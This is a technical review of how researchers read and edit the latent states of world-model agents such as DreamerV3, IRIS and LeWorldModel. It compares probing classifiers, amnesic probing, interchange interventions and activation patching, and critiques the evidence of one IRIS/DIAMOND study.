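# Causal reading and writing of the latent states of world-model agents

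## Latent world models and the agents that use them

A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions. The agent might be a program that plays a video game or a controller that moves a robot arm. In machine learning the idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a controller a second module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *World Models*. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could learn entirely inside simulations generated by its own network. Most of the systems below descend from that work.

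A latent world model predicts latent states, which are internal summaries of the situation, instead of raw images. Each time step has one latent state, made up of a vector of numbers or a set of such vectors (tokens). *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) sets three conditions for calling a model a world model. The state must summarise more than the current observation, it must change in a way that predicts what comes next, and it must reflect the consequences of actions. An image classifier fails the second condition because its internal state does not change over time.

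A world model that predicts a collision between a robot's gripper and a cup holds that prediction as hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers, and some world models have no image decoder to turn the numbers into a picture. An engineer who wants to know what the agent expects, or to correct a wrong expectation before the agent acts on it, has to work with the numbers directly. Reading a latent state means showing which variable a part of it encodes, such as the position of a block, and that the model's later computation depends on that part. Writing to it means changing the encoded value while the model runs, so that its predictions and the agent's actions change to match.

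### The parts of a world model

Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, reduce very different world models to one description. Every model has an encoder, which turns an observation into a latent state, and a transition, which moves the latent state one step forward, usually given an action. (It also needs a starting state and a rule for drawing samples.) Everything else is an optional head, meaning a small network that reads the latent state and outputs something of use:

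- a decoder reconstructs the observation;
- a reward head predicts the reward, the score that the agent learns to maximise;
- a continuation head predicts whether the episode goes on;
- a policy head, or actor, proposes an action;
- a value head, or critic, estimates the total future reward.

Applying the transition repeatedly produces a rollout, a chain of predicted latent states. A rollout is autonomous if it receives no new observations and no further interventions.

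### One time step of DreamerV3

The Dreamer family is the usual example of agents with latent world models. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) tests the third generation, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, and reports that it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. Its successor, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds from recorded data alone (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). DreamerV3 is still a standard object of study, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats it as representative of latent world-model agents.

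DreamerV3's latent state has two parts, a recurrent memory $h_t$ and a stochastic state $z_t$. At each time step the network first updates the memory, before any new image comes in:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Here $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action and $f$ is a recurrent network. Whatever the agent retains about a corridor that it left ten steps ago must sit in $h_t$, because no other route leads from the past to the present. The encoder then combines the memory with the new observation $x_t$ and outputs a probability distribution, from which the model draws the stochastic state:

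$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

All the heads read the pair $(h_t, z_t)$. The actor picks an action from it, the environment responds, and the cycle starts again.

When the model predicts without observing, which researchers call imagination, there is no $x_t$. A separate network, the dynamics predictor, guesses the stochastic state from the memory alone:

$$\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

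The guess $\hat{z}_t$ replaces $z_t$ in the next memory update, and the loop continues. Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, write this loop as three repeated lines that update the memory, sample the stochastic state, and sample an action from the actor. Since an imagined state has the same form as an observed one, every head can take it as input. Hafner and colleagues gave the model five images and a full sequence of actions, and the decoder then produced 45 further frames of video without any more images as input.

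Training pulls the two distributions together with two loss terms. One trains the dynamics predictor to match the encoder's distribution, and the other, with a tenth of the weight, pushes the encoder towards states that are easier to predict. Both terms switch off once the mismatch falls below a small threshold (one nat, about 1.44 bits), so that the encoder does not discard information just to make its states predictable. A third term trains the heads to reconstruct the observation and to predict reward and continuation. Reconstruction matters a good deal for anyone hoping to find scene variables in the state. In the preprint of the same work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) cut off the learning signals one at a time and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction and much less on reward and value prediction.

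The two parts also contain different types of variables. In the 200-million-parameter version, $h_t$ consists of 8,192 continuous numbers, whereas $z_t$ is a set of categorical variables, each of which takes one of 64 codes. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the first Dreamer used continuous Gaussian variables for $z_t$, and DreamerV2 replaced them with categorical ones. The meaning of $h_t$ varies between papers. In Dreamer's own papers it is only the recurrent memory, but Challagundla and colleagues use it for the whole latent state, and Kim uses it for the history of observations and actions.

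### Families of latent state

PlaNet, the predecessor of Dreamer, has the same recurrent design. Other systems also learn a simulator but use a different architecture. IRIS turns each observation into tokens from a learned codebook, a fixed vocabulary of vectors, and a transformer predicts the next tokens much as a language model predicts text. STORM is closer to Dreamer. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it replaces Dreamer's recurrent network with a transformer. A transformer can access earlier states directly, so information about the past need not pass through one memory vector, and an investigator has more places to search and more to change.

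Joint-embedding models drop the reconstruction of pixels. They learn to predict the encoder's own output for a future or hidden part of the input. LeWorldModel, by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), is about the simplest working case:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

The training loss is the squared distance between $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ and $z_{t+1}$, plus a term that keeps the states spread out in a Gaussian distribution. Without the second term, the encoder could reduce the prediction error to zero by mapping every image to the same point. Each state is a single vector of 192 numbers. Maes and colleagues later trained a decoder solely to inspect these states. The decoded rollouts kept the overall layout of the scene but lost finer details such as the angle of the robot's gripper.

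V-JEPA 2 is far larger, and the name covers two models. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained an encoder and a predictor on more than a million hours of internet video. That model fills in missing parts of a video but does not account for an agent's actions, so the encoder alone is not an agent and cannot plan. They then froze the encoder and trained a new, action-conditioned predictor on under 62 hours of robot video to produce V-JEPA 2-AC, which can plan. Its latent state for a single frame is a 16 by 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, about 360,000 in all, and the predictor receives the robot arm's pose as a separate input. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, instead store one vector per object. On a block-pushing task, their planner performed about as well as a patch-based model while using roughly 1% as many input features.

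The reward shapes the state of TD-MPC2 much more directly. *DreamerNav*, a paper on indoor robot navigation, lists TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 as the two leading approaches. Challagundla and colleagues group TD-MPC2 with the joint-embedding models because it predicts in a continuous embedding space. Kim groups it with models that keep only information relevant to value, and this grouping is more informative about what the state contains. Such a state may lack a variable that never affects reward or the choice of action, in which case failing to find the variable would not be a fault in the reading method.

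| System | Latent state at one time step | Image decoder | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | recurrent memory and stochastic state | yes | planner |
| DreamerV3 | recurrent memory and categorical state | yes | learned policy |
| IRIS | sequence of codebook tokens | yes | learned policy |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | grid of patch vectors | no | planner |
| LeWorldModel | one vector of 192 numbers | only for inspection | planner |
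| TD-MPC2 | one embedding trained for the task | no | planner |

DIAMOND, a comparison case, predicts the next image by diffusion, a method that starts from noise and removes it step by step. Its predictions are therefore images that anyone can view. Like any network, it has internal activations, but it does not carry a compact latent state from one time step to the next.

### Learned policy and planner

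Dreamer uses its world model to train a policy, which is one of two ways an agent can use such a model. The model and the actor together produce imagined rollouts of 15 steps, starting from states in the agent's earlier experience. The reward head predicts the reward at each step, and the critic estimates the total reward after the last one. Training then makes actions that led to higher totals more likely. When the trained agent acts, it samples an action from the actor without simulating future steps.

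Once Dreamer's policy has been trained, the decoder, the reward head and the imagined rollouts can go, but the encoder and the memory update must still run at every step because the actor reads $(h_t, z_t)$. Maes and colleagues describe the world model as no longer required after such training, which is true only of some parts of Dreamer. Benfeghoul and colleagues used the actor's dependence on the latent state by adjusting $h_t$ with gradient steps, just before the actor chose an action, to make the imagined future less uncertain. In 3D navigation tasks, both the reconstructions and the agent's performance improved. They wanted a better estimate of the situation and did not target any particular variable, but a targeted change to the state would affect the action by the same route.

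A planner does its work at the moment of acting. In LeWorldModel the user supplies an image of the goal, which the encoder turns into a latent state $z_g$. The planner looks for the action sequence whose predicted final state, $H$ steps ahead, comes closest to it:

$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

The planner samples many action sequences, rolls each one out through the transition, keeps the best ones, and samples again from a distribution fitted to them. After several rounds, the agent executes only the first action or first few actions, observes the result, and plans again, because prediction errors accumulate over a long rollout. This replanning is called model predictive control. V-JEPA 2-AC plans the same way, but with a slightly different distance measure. In three reaching tasks, it brought a real robot arm to within 4 cm of the goal in laboratories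 that were not in its training data.

A latent state affects behaviour differently in the two designs. In a planner, changing the state affects the action only through the rollouts that start from it. Dreamer's actor computes the action directly from the current state, without a rollout, so a change to the state might alter only the predicted future or only the action.

### Activations, directions and R²

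Neural networks compute in layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A latent state is one set of activations, but an investigator can also read or alter the activations inside any of the 12 layers of LeWorldModel's encoder or the 6 layers of its predictor.

A vector of $n$ activations is a point in an $n$-dimensional space. A linear direction in that space is a fixed vector $v$ of length one. The product $v \cdot x$ measures how far the activation vector $x$ extends along $v$. Adding a multiple of $v$ to $x$ moves the point along that direction only. If the horizontal position of a block rises steadily with $v \cdot x$, the position has a linear direction. Some variables need more than one direction. An angle, for example, wraps around at 360 degrees, so it fits naturally on a circle, which takes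 two directions. All the points reachable by combining a few directions form a subspace.

To find out whether a variable is present at all, researchers usually fit a probe, a small model that predicts the variable from the network's frozen activations. The common score for numerical variables is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ are the true values, $\hat{y}_i$ are the probe's predictions and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the true values. A score of 1 means the probe predicts perfectly, 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means it does worse than that.

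Some papers report the correlation $r$ instead of R². Unlike R², $r$ is unaffected by a constant offset or a wrong scale in the predictions, so its square equals R² only when the predictions have neither error. On the block-pushing task Push-T, a linear probe recovered the angle of the block from LeWorldModel's state with a correlation of 0.902, or an R² of about 0.81 if neither error is present, and a small nonlinear network reached a correlation of 0.990. These errors can be large, however. For the agent's location, linear probes on LeWorldModel and on DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen image encoder, had almost the same correlation (0.974 and 0.977), yet the squared error on DINO-WM was about 36 times as large.

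## How a causal reading differs from a probing classifier

The high correlations that Maes and colleagues measured on Push-T show that a probe trained on labelled examples can extract a block's angle from LeWorldModel's state. They don't show whether LeWorldModel's own predictor uses that angle. Most of the arguments about this gap, and most of the attempts to close it, come from research on language models and carry over to world models with a few changes.

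### What a probe measures

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the method a formal description. An original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output, and $f_l(x)$ stands for its activations at layer $l$. The probe is a second function $g$, which researchers fit on a separate set of inputs labelled with some property $z$:

$$g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$$

For a world model, $x$ might be a frame of the video game Breakout, $f_l(x)$ the latent state and $z$ the ball's horizontal position. The probe's score on new examples estimates how much information about $z$ a probe of that type can extract from the activations, given that number of training examples.

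A probe's score means little without a comparison. The weakest baseline is a classifier that always guesses the most common answer. A stronger one is the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, which can do well because random features preserve much of the input. As an upper reference point, researchers can train a dedicated network to predict $z$ directly. For world models, the raw images are also a useful comparison. A latent state computed from images cannot contain more information about the ball than the images do, so the encoder can only make that information easier to extract.

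A high probe score shows that $z$ is decodable, but not that the rest of the network uses $z$ or that the model's dynamics are right.

### Where a high score can come from

Sometimes a probe is accurate because it has learned the task itself. If the activations preserve the whole input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They started with part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. In the control version, each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

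On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have got most of its real-task score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity. (In work on editing, the same word means how far an edit changes its target and leaves unrelated variables alone.) Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. A probe on the first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than one on the second, but 5.4 points less selective.

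The usual remedy is a simpler probe. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced the control score to 80.6% and lowered the score on the real task by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. Belinkov explains that this accounts for the probe's complexity as well as its accuracy.

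Control tasks are hard to transfer to world models because they rely on repetition. A probe can reuse a tag it memorised for a word in the training text when that word recurs in the test text, but exact latent states rarely recur in video. Shuffling the labels among frames resembles this control but is much weaker, because no probe, whatever its size, can predict shuffled labels on new frames. A bad score on shuffled labels therefore does not measure how much the probe could have learned by itself.

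A probe may also rely on a correlate of the variable. Suppose the recorded Breakout games come from a player who keeps the paddle under the ball. A probe for the ball could then score well by reading the paddle. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the state encodes the variable perfectly. Their proof covers linear classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. They assume that the state splits cleanly into features caused by the concept and other features, and that the concept's own features are enough for 100% accuracy. If the other features also separate the examples closest to the boundary, giving them some weight widens the margin. The trained probe therefore relies on them, even though they don't improve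 its accuracy.

For a causal reading, the most important objection to probing is that a network may encode information it never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest of these encoders with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary text and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, it fell to about 61% for both encoders, which was still above chance.

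Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task to test whether a probe can detect information that a network does not need. The network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states encoded it less.

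This objection is stronger for world models. Training on image reconstruction makes the state carry whatever is visible, including things that neither the transition nor the actor needs. The image decoder may need a variable that the actor does not use, so whether a variable is in use depends on which part of the agent is being considered. Simple probes and control tasks do not help, because they test only the probe.

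### Removing the information and measuring the damage

If a model uses a property, removing that property from its activations should worsen its performance. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech, then projected the activations to remove the directions the classifier used. They repeated this with new classifiers until no linear classifier could do noticeably better than guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer, which had predicted about 94% of the words correctly before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

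| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (grammatical role) | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

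A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the information in earlier layers, in which case the result applies only to the last step of the computation. They found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction, although six properties are too few to conclude much from.

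Removal can also destroy more than its target. BERT's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, and INLP removed 738 directions to erase dependency labels. This left little information of any kind, which is why removing random directions was nearly as destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties they tested. They then tried two methods that remove only one direction per class, or 41 for dependency labels. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the average of each class from the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5% with mean projection and 86.8% with LEACE, while removing 41 random directions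 left it at about 94%. BERT therefore does use dependency information, but the effect is closer to 7 or 15 points than to the original 87.

The proof by Kumar and colleagues also applies to removing a concept, because INLP relies on a probe to find what it should remove. If the probe gives weight to correlated features, the first projection damages them, and later projections cannot repair the damage. When Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to a classifier that did not use the concept at all, the classifier either began to use it or did worse at its main task. A drop in performance after removal is therefore weak evidence that the model used the concept, unless the removal is precise and the controls are good.

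Even if the ball's position could be removed perfectly, worse predictions would show only that the model relied on something that was removed. An engineer also wants to know whether a state with the ball on the left makes the model predict a ball on the left.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

A causal reading is the stronger claim, and the theory of causal abstraction defines it exactly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares two models of the same computation. The low-level model is the network, with every activation as a variable, and the high-level model is a simple algorithm that a person can understand. An alignment assigns each high-level variable a group of activations and a rule that translates their values into a value of the variable. It ignores activations outside these groups. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if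 changing the activations, running the network and translating the result always gives the same outcome as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running it.

The standard way to test an alignment is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. The investigator runs the network on the source, records the activations that supposedly carry the variable, and substitutes them for the corresponding activations in the run on the base. If the alignment is correct, the output should match what the algorithm gives for the base when only that variable takes its value from the source.

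In the worked example by Geiger and colleagues, a network receives four shapes and must classify whether the first two and the last two stand in the same relation, with both pairs equal or both unequal. The obvious algorithm computes whether each pair is equal and compares the two answers. For the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair is equal, so the output is False. For the source input square, triangle, triangle, triangle, only the second pair is equal, so the output is again False. The test copies the values of the four neurons aligned with "the first pair is equal" from the source run into the base run. In the algorithm, both pairs are now unequal and the answer becomes True, so the network's output must also change to True, even though both original inputs give False. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs and 6,561 combinations of base and source,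 and Geiger and colleagues checked by computer that their hand-built network passes every such test.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the two agree. If a variable is spread over many neurons, as it may be, researchers can rotate the activation space, swap values along the new axes and rotate back.

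Copied activations have an advantage over arbitrary changes because the network produces the copied values on some input, even if their combination with the rest of the base run is new. Adding a large multiple of a direction can push a network into states it never otherwise reaches, and its behaviour in those states is weak evidence of how it normally works.

For a world model, the simple causal model describes how the scene changes. Let $T$ be the transition, $E_k$ an edit intended to set the position $p$ to $k$, $\pi$ the translation from latent states to scene variables, and $M$ the simple causal model. A causal reading of $p$ requires, for many states $z$, actions $a$ and values $k$:

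$$\pi\big(T(E_k(z), a)\big) \approx M\big(\pi(z)\ \text{with}\ p = k,\; a\big)$$

If the edit moves the ball 10 pixels to the left, the model must next predict the ball where it would go from that new position, and its predictions for everything that does not depend on the ball must stay the same.

### Where to measure the effect of an edit

An investigator can look for the effect of an edit in four places:

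- the readout of a probe applied to the edited activations themselves;
- the next prediction, after the transition has run once;
- a later prediction, several steps into an autonomous rollout;
- the agent's action.

After an edit along a probe's direction, that probe's readout is almost no evidence that the edit worked, because the readout is nearly guaranteed to change. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ from the activations $h$. Adding a vector of length $\alpha$ in the direction of $w$ raises the readout by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$, whatever network the activations came from and even if they are random numbers. A separately trained probe is slightly more informative, but it may rely on the same correlates and unused copies. Belinkov describes an early experiment that separated the probe's readout from the effect on the network. Giulianelli and colleagues used the gradients of a probe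 for singular and plural to alter a language model's activations. The probe's score went up, "as may be expected". The stronger evidence was that the language model also did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement.

A toy world model shows how far the four measurements can diverge. Its latent state has three numbers $(p, v, c)$: the position of an object, its velocity, and a copy of the position that the transition writes but never reads. One step of the transition is:

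$$p' = p + v, \qquad v' = v, \qquad c' = p + v$$

In ordinary operation $p$ and $c$ are always equal, so a probe on either number recovers the position with an R² of 1, and ordinary data cannot show which one matters. We add an actor that reads the position from $c$ and presses a button when it reaches 5. The starting state is $(2, 1, 2)$.

| Edit | Probe on $c$ right after the edit | Next state | State after two steps | Button |
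|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | (3, 1, 3) | (4, 1, 4) | not pressed |
| set $c$ to 5 | 5 | (3, 1, 3) | (4, 1, 4) | pressed at once, then released |
| set $p$ to 5 | 2 | (6, 1, 6) | (7, 1, 7) | pressed from the next step on |

Setting $c$ to 5 makes the probe on $c$ read 5 but changes nothing in the predicted future, since the transition overwrites $c$ with 3. Setting $p$ to 5 changes every later prediction correctly, but the probe still reads 2. Someone who relied on that probe would accept the first edit and reject the second, even though only the second works. An interchange intervention gives the correct result for both variables. Copying $p$ from a source state with position 5 makes the next position 6, which matches the rule "position plus velocity", while copying $c$ from the same state leaves the next position at 3.

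The button shows that actions need a separate test. This actor responds immediately to an edit that does not affect the transition, and one step late to an edit that does. A planner that scores only predicted states would not respond to the edit of $c$.

In the same example, a linear probe fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, would divide its weight equally between $p$ and $c$. Shifting the state along the probe's direction then changes both numbers, but only the change in $p$ affects the prediction. So if a model responds to such a shift, some part of the direction matters, but the model may not use the rest of what the probe reads.

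### Othello-GPT

The precedent for this type of test is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far, without ever seeing a board. The rules of Othello provide an exact causal model of how the board determines the legal moves. An investigator can therefore change a disc from black to white in the transformer's activations and check whether the predicted moves are legal on the altered board.

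In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained transformers of different sizes on a board game. A linear probe could decode information about the board even from a network with one layer and one attention head (the component that lets a transformer draw on other positions in its input). Interventions had a causal effect only in certain layers and at certain game lengths. The deeper networks made better use of the information, so a probe could find it in networks too shallow to use it well.

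### Probes and shifts in IRIS and DIAMOND

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applies both probes and interventions to two reinforcement learning world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. This version of IRIS has 16 tokens per image, arranged in a 4 by 4 grid, and a 10-layer transformer. DIAMOND's network is a U-Net, which compresses an image in stages down to a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and then expands it again. Skip connections carry detail directly from the compressing half to the expanding half.

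Zhang took the true positions and scores from the memory of the simulated Atari console and probed every layer on 10,000 frames per game, with ridge regression and with a small nonlinear network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP). The R² values for Breakout, each from the best layer, were as follows:

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
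| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, MLP probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, MLP probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect figures for the paddle and the score are almost no evidence about the world models, because probes on raw pixels give the same result. The ball is more informative. Its position can't be recovered from raw pixels, but in both models its horizontal position is fairly easy to extract, and its vertical position much less so. In IRIS, nearly all of this information is available before the transformer, which adds only 0.02 to the image tokeniser's 0.83. Both models did better in Pong, with linear scores of 0.97 and 0.98 for the ball.

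Zhang's other baselines are easy to beat. Shuffled labels have the weakness described above, and the model with random weights scored −1.14 even on the paddle, which can be decoded almost perfectly from raw pixels.

Zhang concludes that the encoding is approximately linear. This holds for IRIS, where the MLP scores at most 0.06 higher than the linear probe. In DIAMOND it depends on the layer. At the bottleneck the MLP scores 0.04 higher for the ball, but in one of the expanding layers the linear probe scored −0.27 and the MLP 0.91. Editing that layer along a straight direction would be unlikely to move the ball.

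To intervene, Zhang shifted the activations in layer 5 of IRIS along the direction of the ridge probe by different amounts $\alpha$. Zhang then measured the change in next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The correlation between the size of the shift and the KL divergence was 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the representations.

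That correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. It relates the size of the shift to the size of the change in the network's output, but doesn't measure whether the predicted ball or paddle moved to the intended position. A larger shift changes the output more along almost any direction that affects it. For small shifts, the KL divergence of a smooth network grows roughly with the square of the shift, and an exact quadratic sampled at even steps from zero has a correlation of about 0.96 to 0.97 with the size of the shift. The divergences here were small, 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball at a shift of 40, so the reported correlation is about what any direction with some effect might give. A comparison with random directions would have helped settle this, but the paper reports none.

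The paddle's effect was about 16 times the ball's, and Zhang suggests that IRIS relies more on the paddle. But the shifts had the same length in activation space, which need not correspond to the same distance on the screen. The ball is also tiny, so moving it would change few of the 16 tokens.

In another test, Zhang replaced the image tokens one at a time with zeros, an average token or a random one, and again measured the KL divergence. The three methods ranked the tokens in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.92. This agreement shows that the ranking is robust to the replacement method, but it isn't evidence about any particular variable. The most important token covered the corner with the score and some of the bricks, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. Zhang also reports a correlation between the effect of replacing a token and its distance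 to the ball, 0.56 in Breakout and 0.13 in Pong. If the sign is as printed, tokens further from the ball mattered more, which hardly supports the claim that the model concentrates on objects. Replacing a token also removes everything in that part of the image at once.

Of the four places, the study has evidence from only one that counts, the next prediction. Zhang reports shifts along probe directions only for IRIS on Breakout. The study includes no interventions on DIAMOND's activations and no results for longer rollouts or actions. Zhang acknowledges that shifting along a single direction is a coarse intervention and that probes on single frames may miss information about motion. An interchange test on the same model would come closer to a causal reading. It would copy the supposed paddle component from one Breakout frame into another, let IRIS predict the next frame, and count how often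 the paddle appears where the source frame and the action would put it, with the ball and bricks unchanged.

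## Ways of writing to a latent state

Copying the paddle from one Breakout frame into another, the test that would give a clearer answer for IRIS, is one example of a write. A write stops the model at a chosen place and time, replaces the activation there with a function of itself, and lets the model continue. Challagundla and colleagues express it as:

$$h_{n,t} \leftarrow \varphi_{n,t}(h_{n,t})$$

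Here $n$ is the site in the network, such as the output of a layer, $t$ is the time step and $\varphi$ is the edit. The methods below are different choices of $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ returns a constant, the edit erases everything else the activation contained. Moving one block while keeping the rest of the scene therefore requires an edit whose result depends on the old activation.

Geiger and colleagues extended the theory of causal abstraction to such edits because one neuron often contributes to several variables. For two targets to count as separate features, edits to them must give the same result in either order, and a second edit to one target must overwrite the first. Setting the state's component along a direction satisfies the overwriting rule, since setting it to 5 and then to 7 leaves it at 7. Adding a vector doesn't, because adding it twice moves the state twice as far. The difference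 matters when an engineer repeats an edit at every step of a rollout.

### Choosing the site, the time and the noise

In a language model, choosing where to edit mostly means choosing a layer and a token. In a world model, the options are the encoder's output, the recurrent memory, the layers inside the transition, and the logits of the predicted state (the scores that the model converts into probabilities for each code). An edit to the encoder's output changes the model's input from the current frame but not its memory of earlier frames, so an edit that moves a block may leave the state with that block in two places. An edit to the memory reaches every head and the next memory update, but the memory mixes many variables. An edit to the logits changes a prediction before the model samples from it.

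In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared editing methods on three world models and had to choose a different site in each. In DreamerV3 they edited the logits of the predicted stochastic state (32 variables with 16 codes each) but not the recurrent memory, so their DreamerV3 results apply only to edits of the predicted state. In STORM they edited 1,024 such logits but not the transformer's stored history. DIAMOND has no compact latent state, so they edited the last expanding block of its U-Net, which has 262,144 activations, in each of the three denoising passes that produce a frame.

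The number of edited time steps matters too. LeWorldModel encodes a new image each time it replans, so an edit to the old state does not carry over to the new one, and the engineer has to repeat it. Dreamer's memory can carry an edit forward to later steps. Repeating an edit at every step may hold a variable at the requested value, but the result then doesn't show whether the model's own transition would have kept it there.

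Discrete states change in jumps when edited. If a variable has two codes with logits 2 and 0, the first code has a probability of 0.88. Raising the second logit by 1 lowers this probability to 0.73. For a fixed set of random draws, the sampled code flips in about 15% of cases and stays the same in the rest. An edit made after the draw can blend the two codes equally, but the transition never received such a blend as input in training.

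Because of this sampling, two rollouts from the same state differ even without an edit. Yao and colleagues therefore gave the edited and unedited rollouts the same random draws and the same actions. DreamerV3 samples by adding a random number to each logit and picking the code with the highest total. If both rollouts use the same random numbers, the first difference between them must come from the edit, and an edit of zero must reproduce the unedited rollout exactly, which Yao and colleagues confirmed. Fixing the actions isolates the edit's effect on the transition. To test whether the edit changes the agent's behavior, an investigator has to let the actor or planner choose the actions in both rollouts.

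### Ablation and projection

Ablation sets part of an activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Projection removes only the component along a direction $v$ of length one:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Ablating a chosen neuron requires no labels, while projection needs labelled activations to find the direction. Neither sets a variable to a new value.

Zero is not always a neutral value. If a model encodes a block's position as its distance from the centre of the table, setting that distance to zero moves the block to the centre. If an investigator sets all 16 logits of a DreamerV3 variable to zero, all 16 codes become equally likely and the model draws one at random, even if its original prediction was confident. Replacing a value with its average is often safer, but the average can describe a situation that never occurs, such as a half-open door in a game where doors are either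 open or closed.

### Activation patching and the recovery rate

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another, as in an interchange intervention. Researchers usually call the source input "clean" and the base input "corrupted". Challagundla and colleagues measure the effect with the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

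Here $m$ is a measurement of the output. Suppose the model predicts a ball at pixel 40 in the clean run and at pixel 20 in the corrupted run. If the patch moves the predicted ball to pixel 32, the recovery rate is (32 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.6.

Challagundla and colleagues limit the rate to values between 0 and 1, which hides some failures. A patch that moved the ball to pixel 12 would have a rate of −0.4, but they would report it as 0, the same as no effect. A patch that overshot to pixel 50 would have a rate of 1.5, but they would report it as perfect recovery. The rate is also unstable when the clean and corrupted measurements are close together, because dividing by their small difference magnifies any error.

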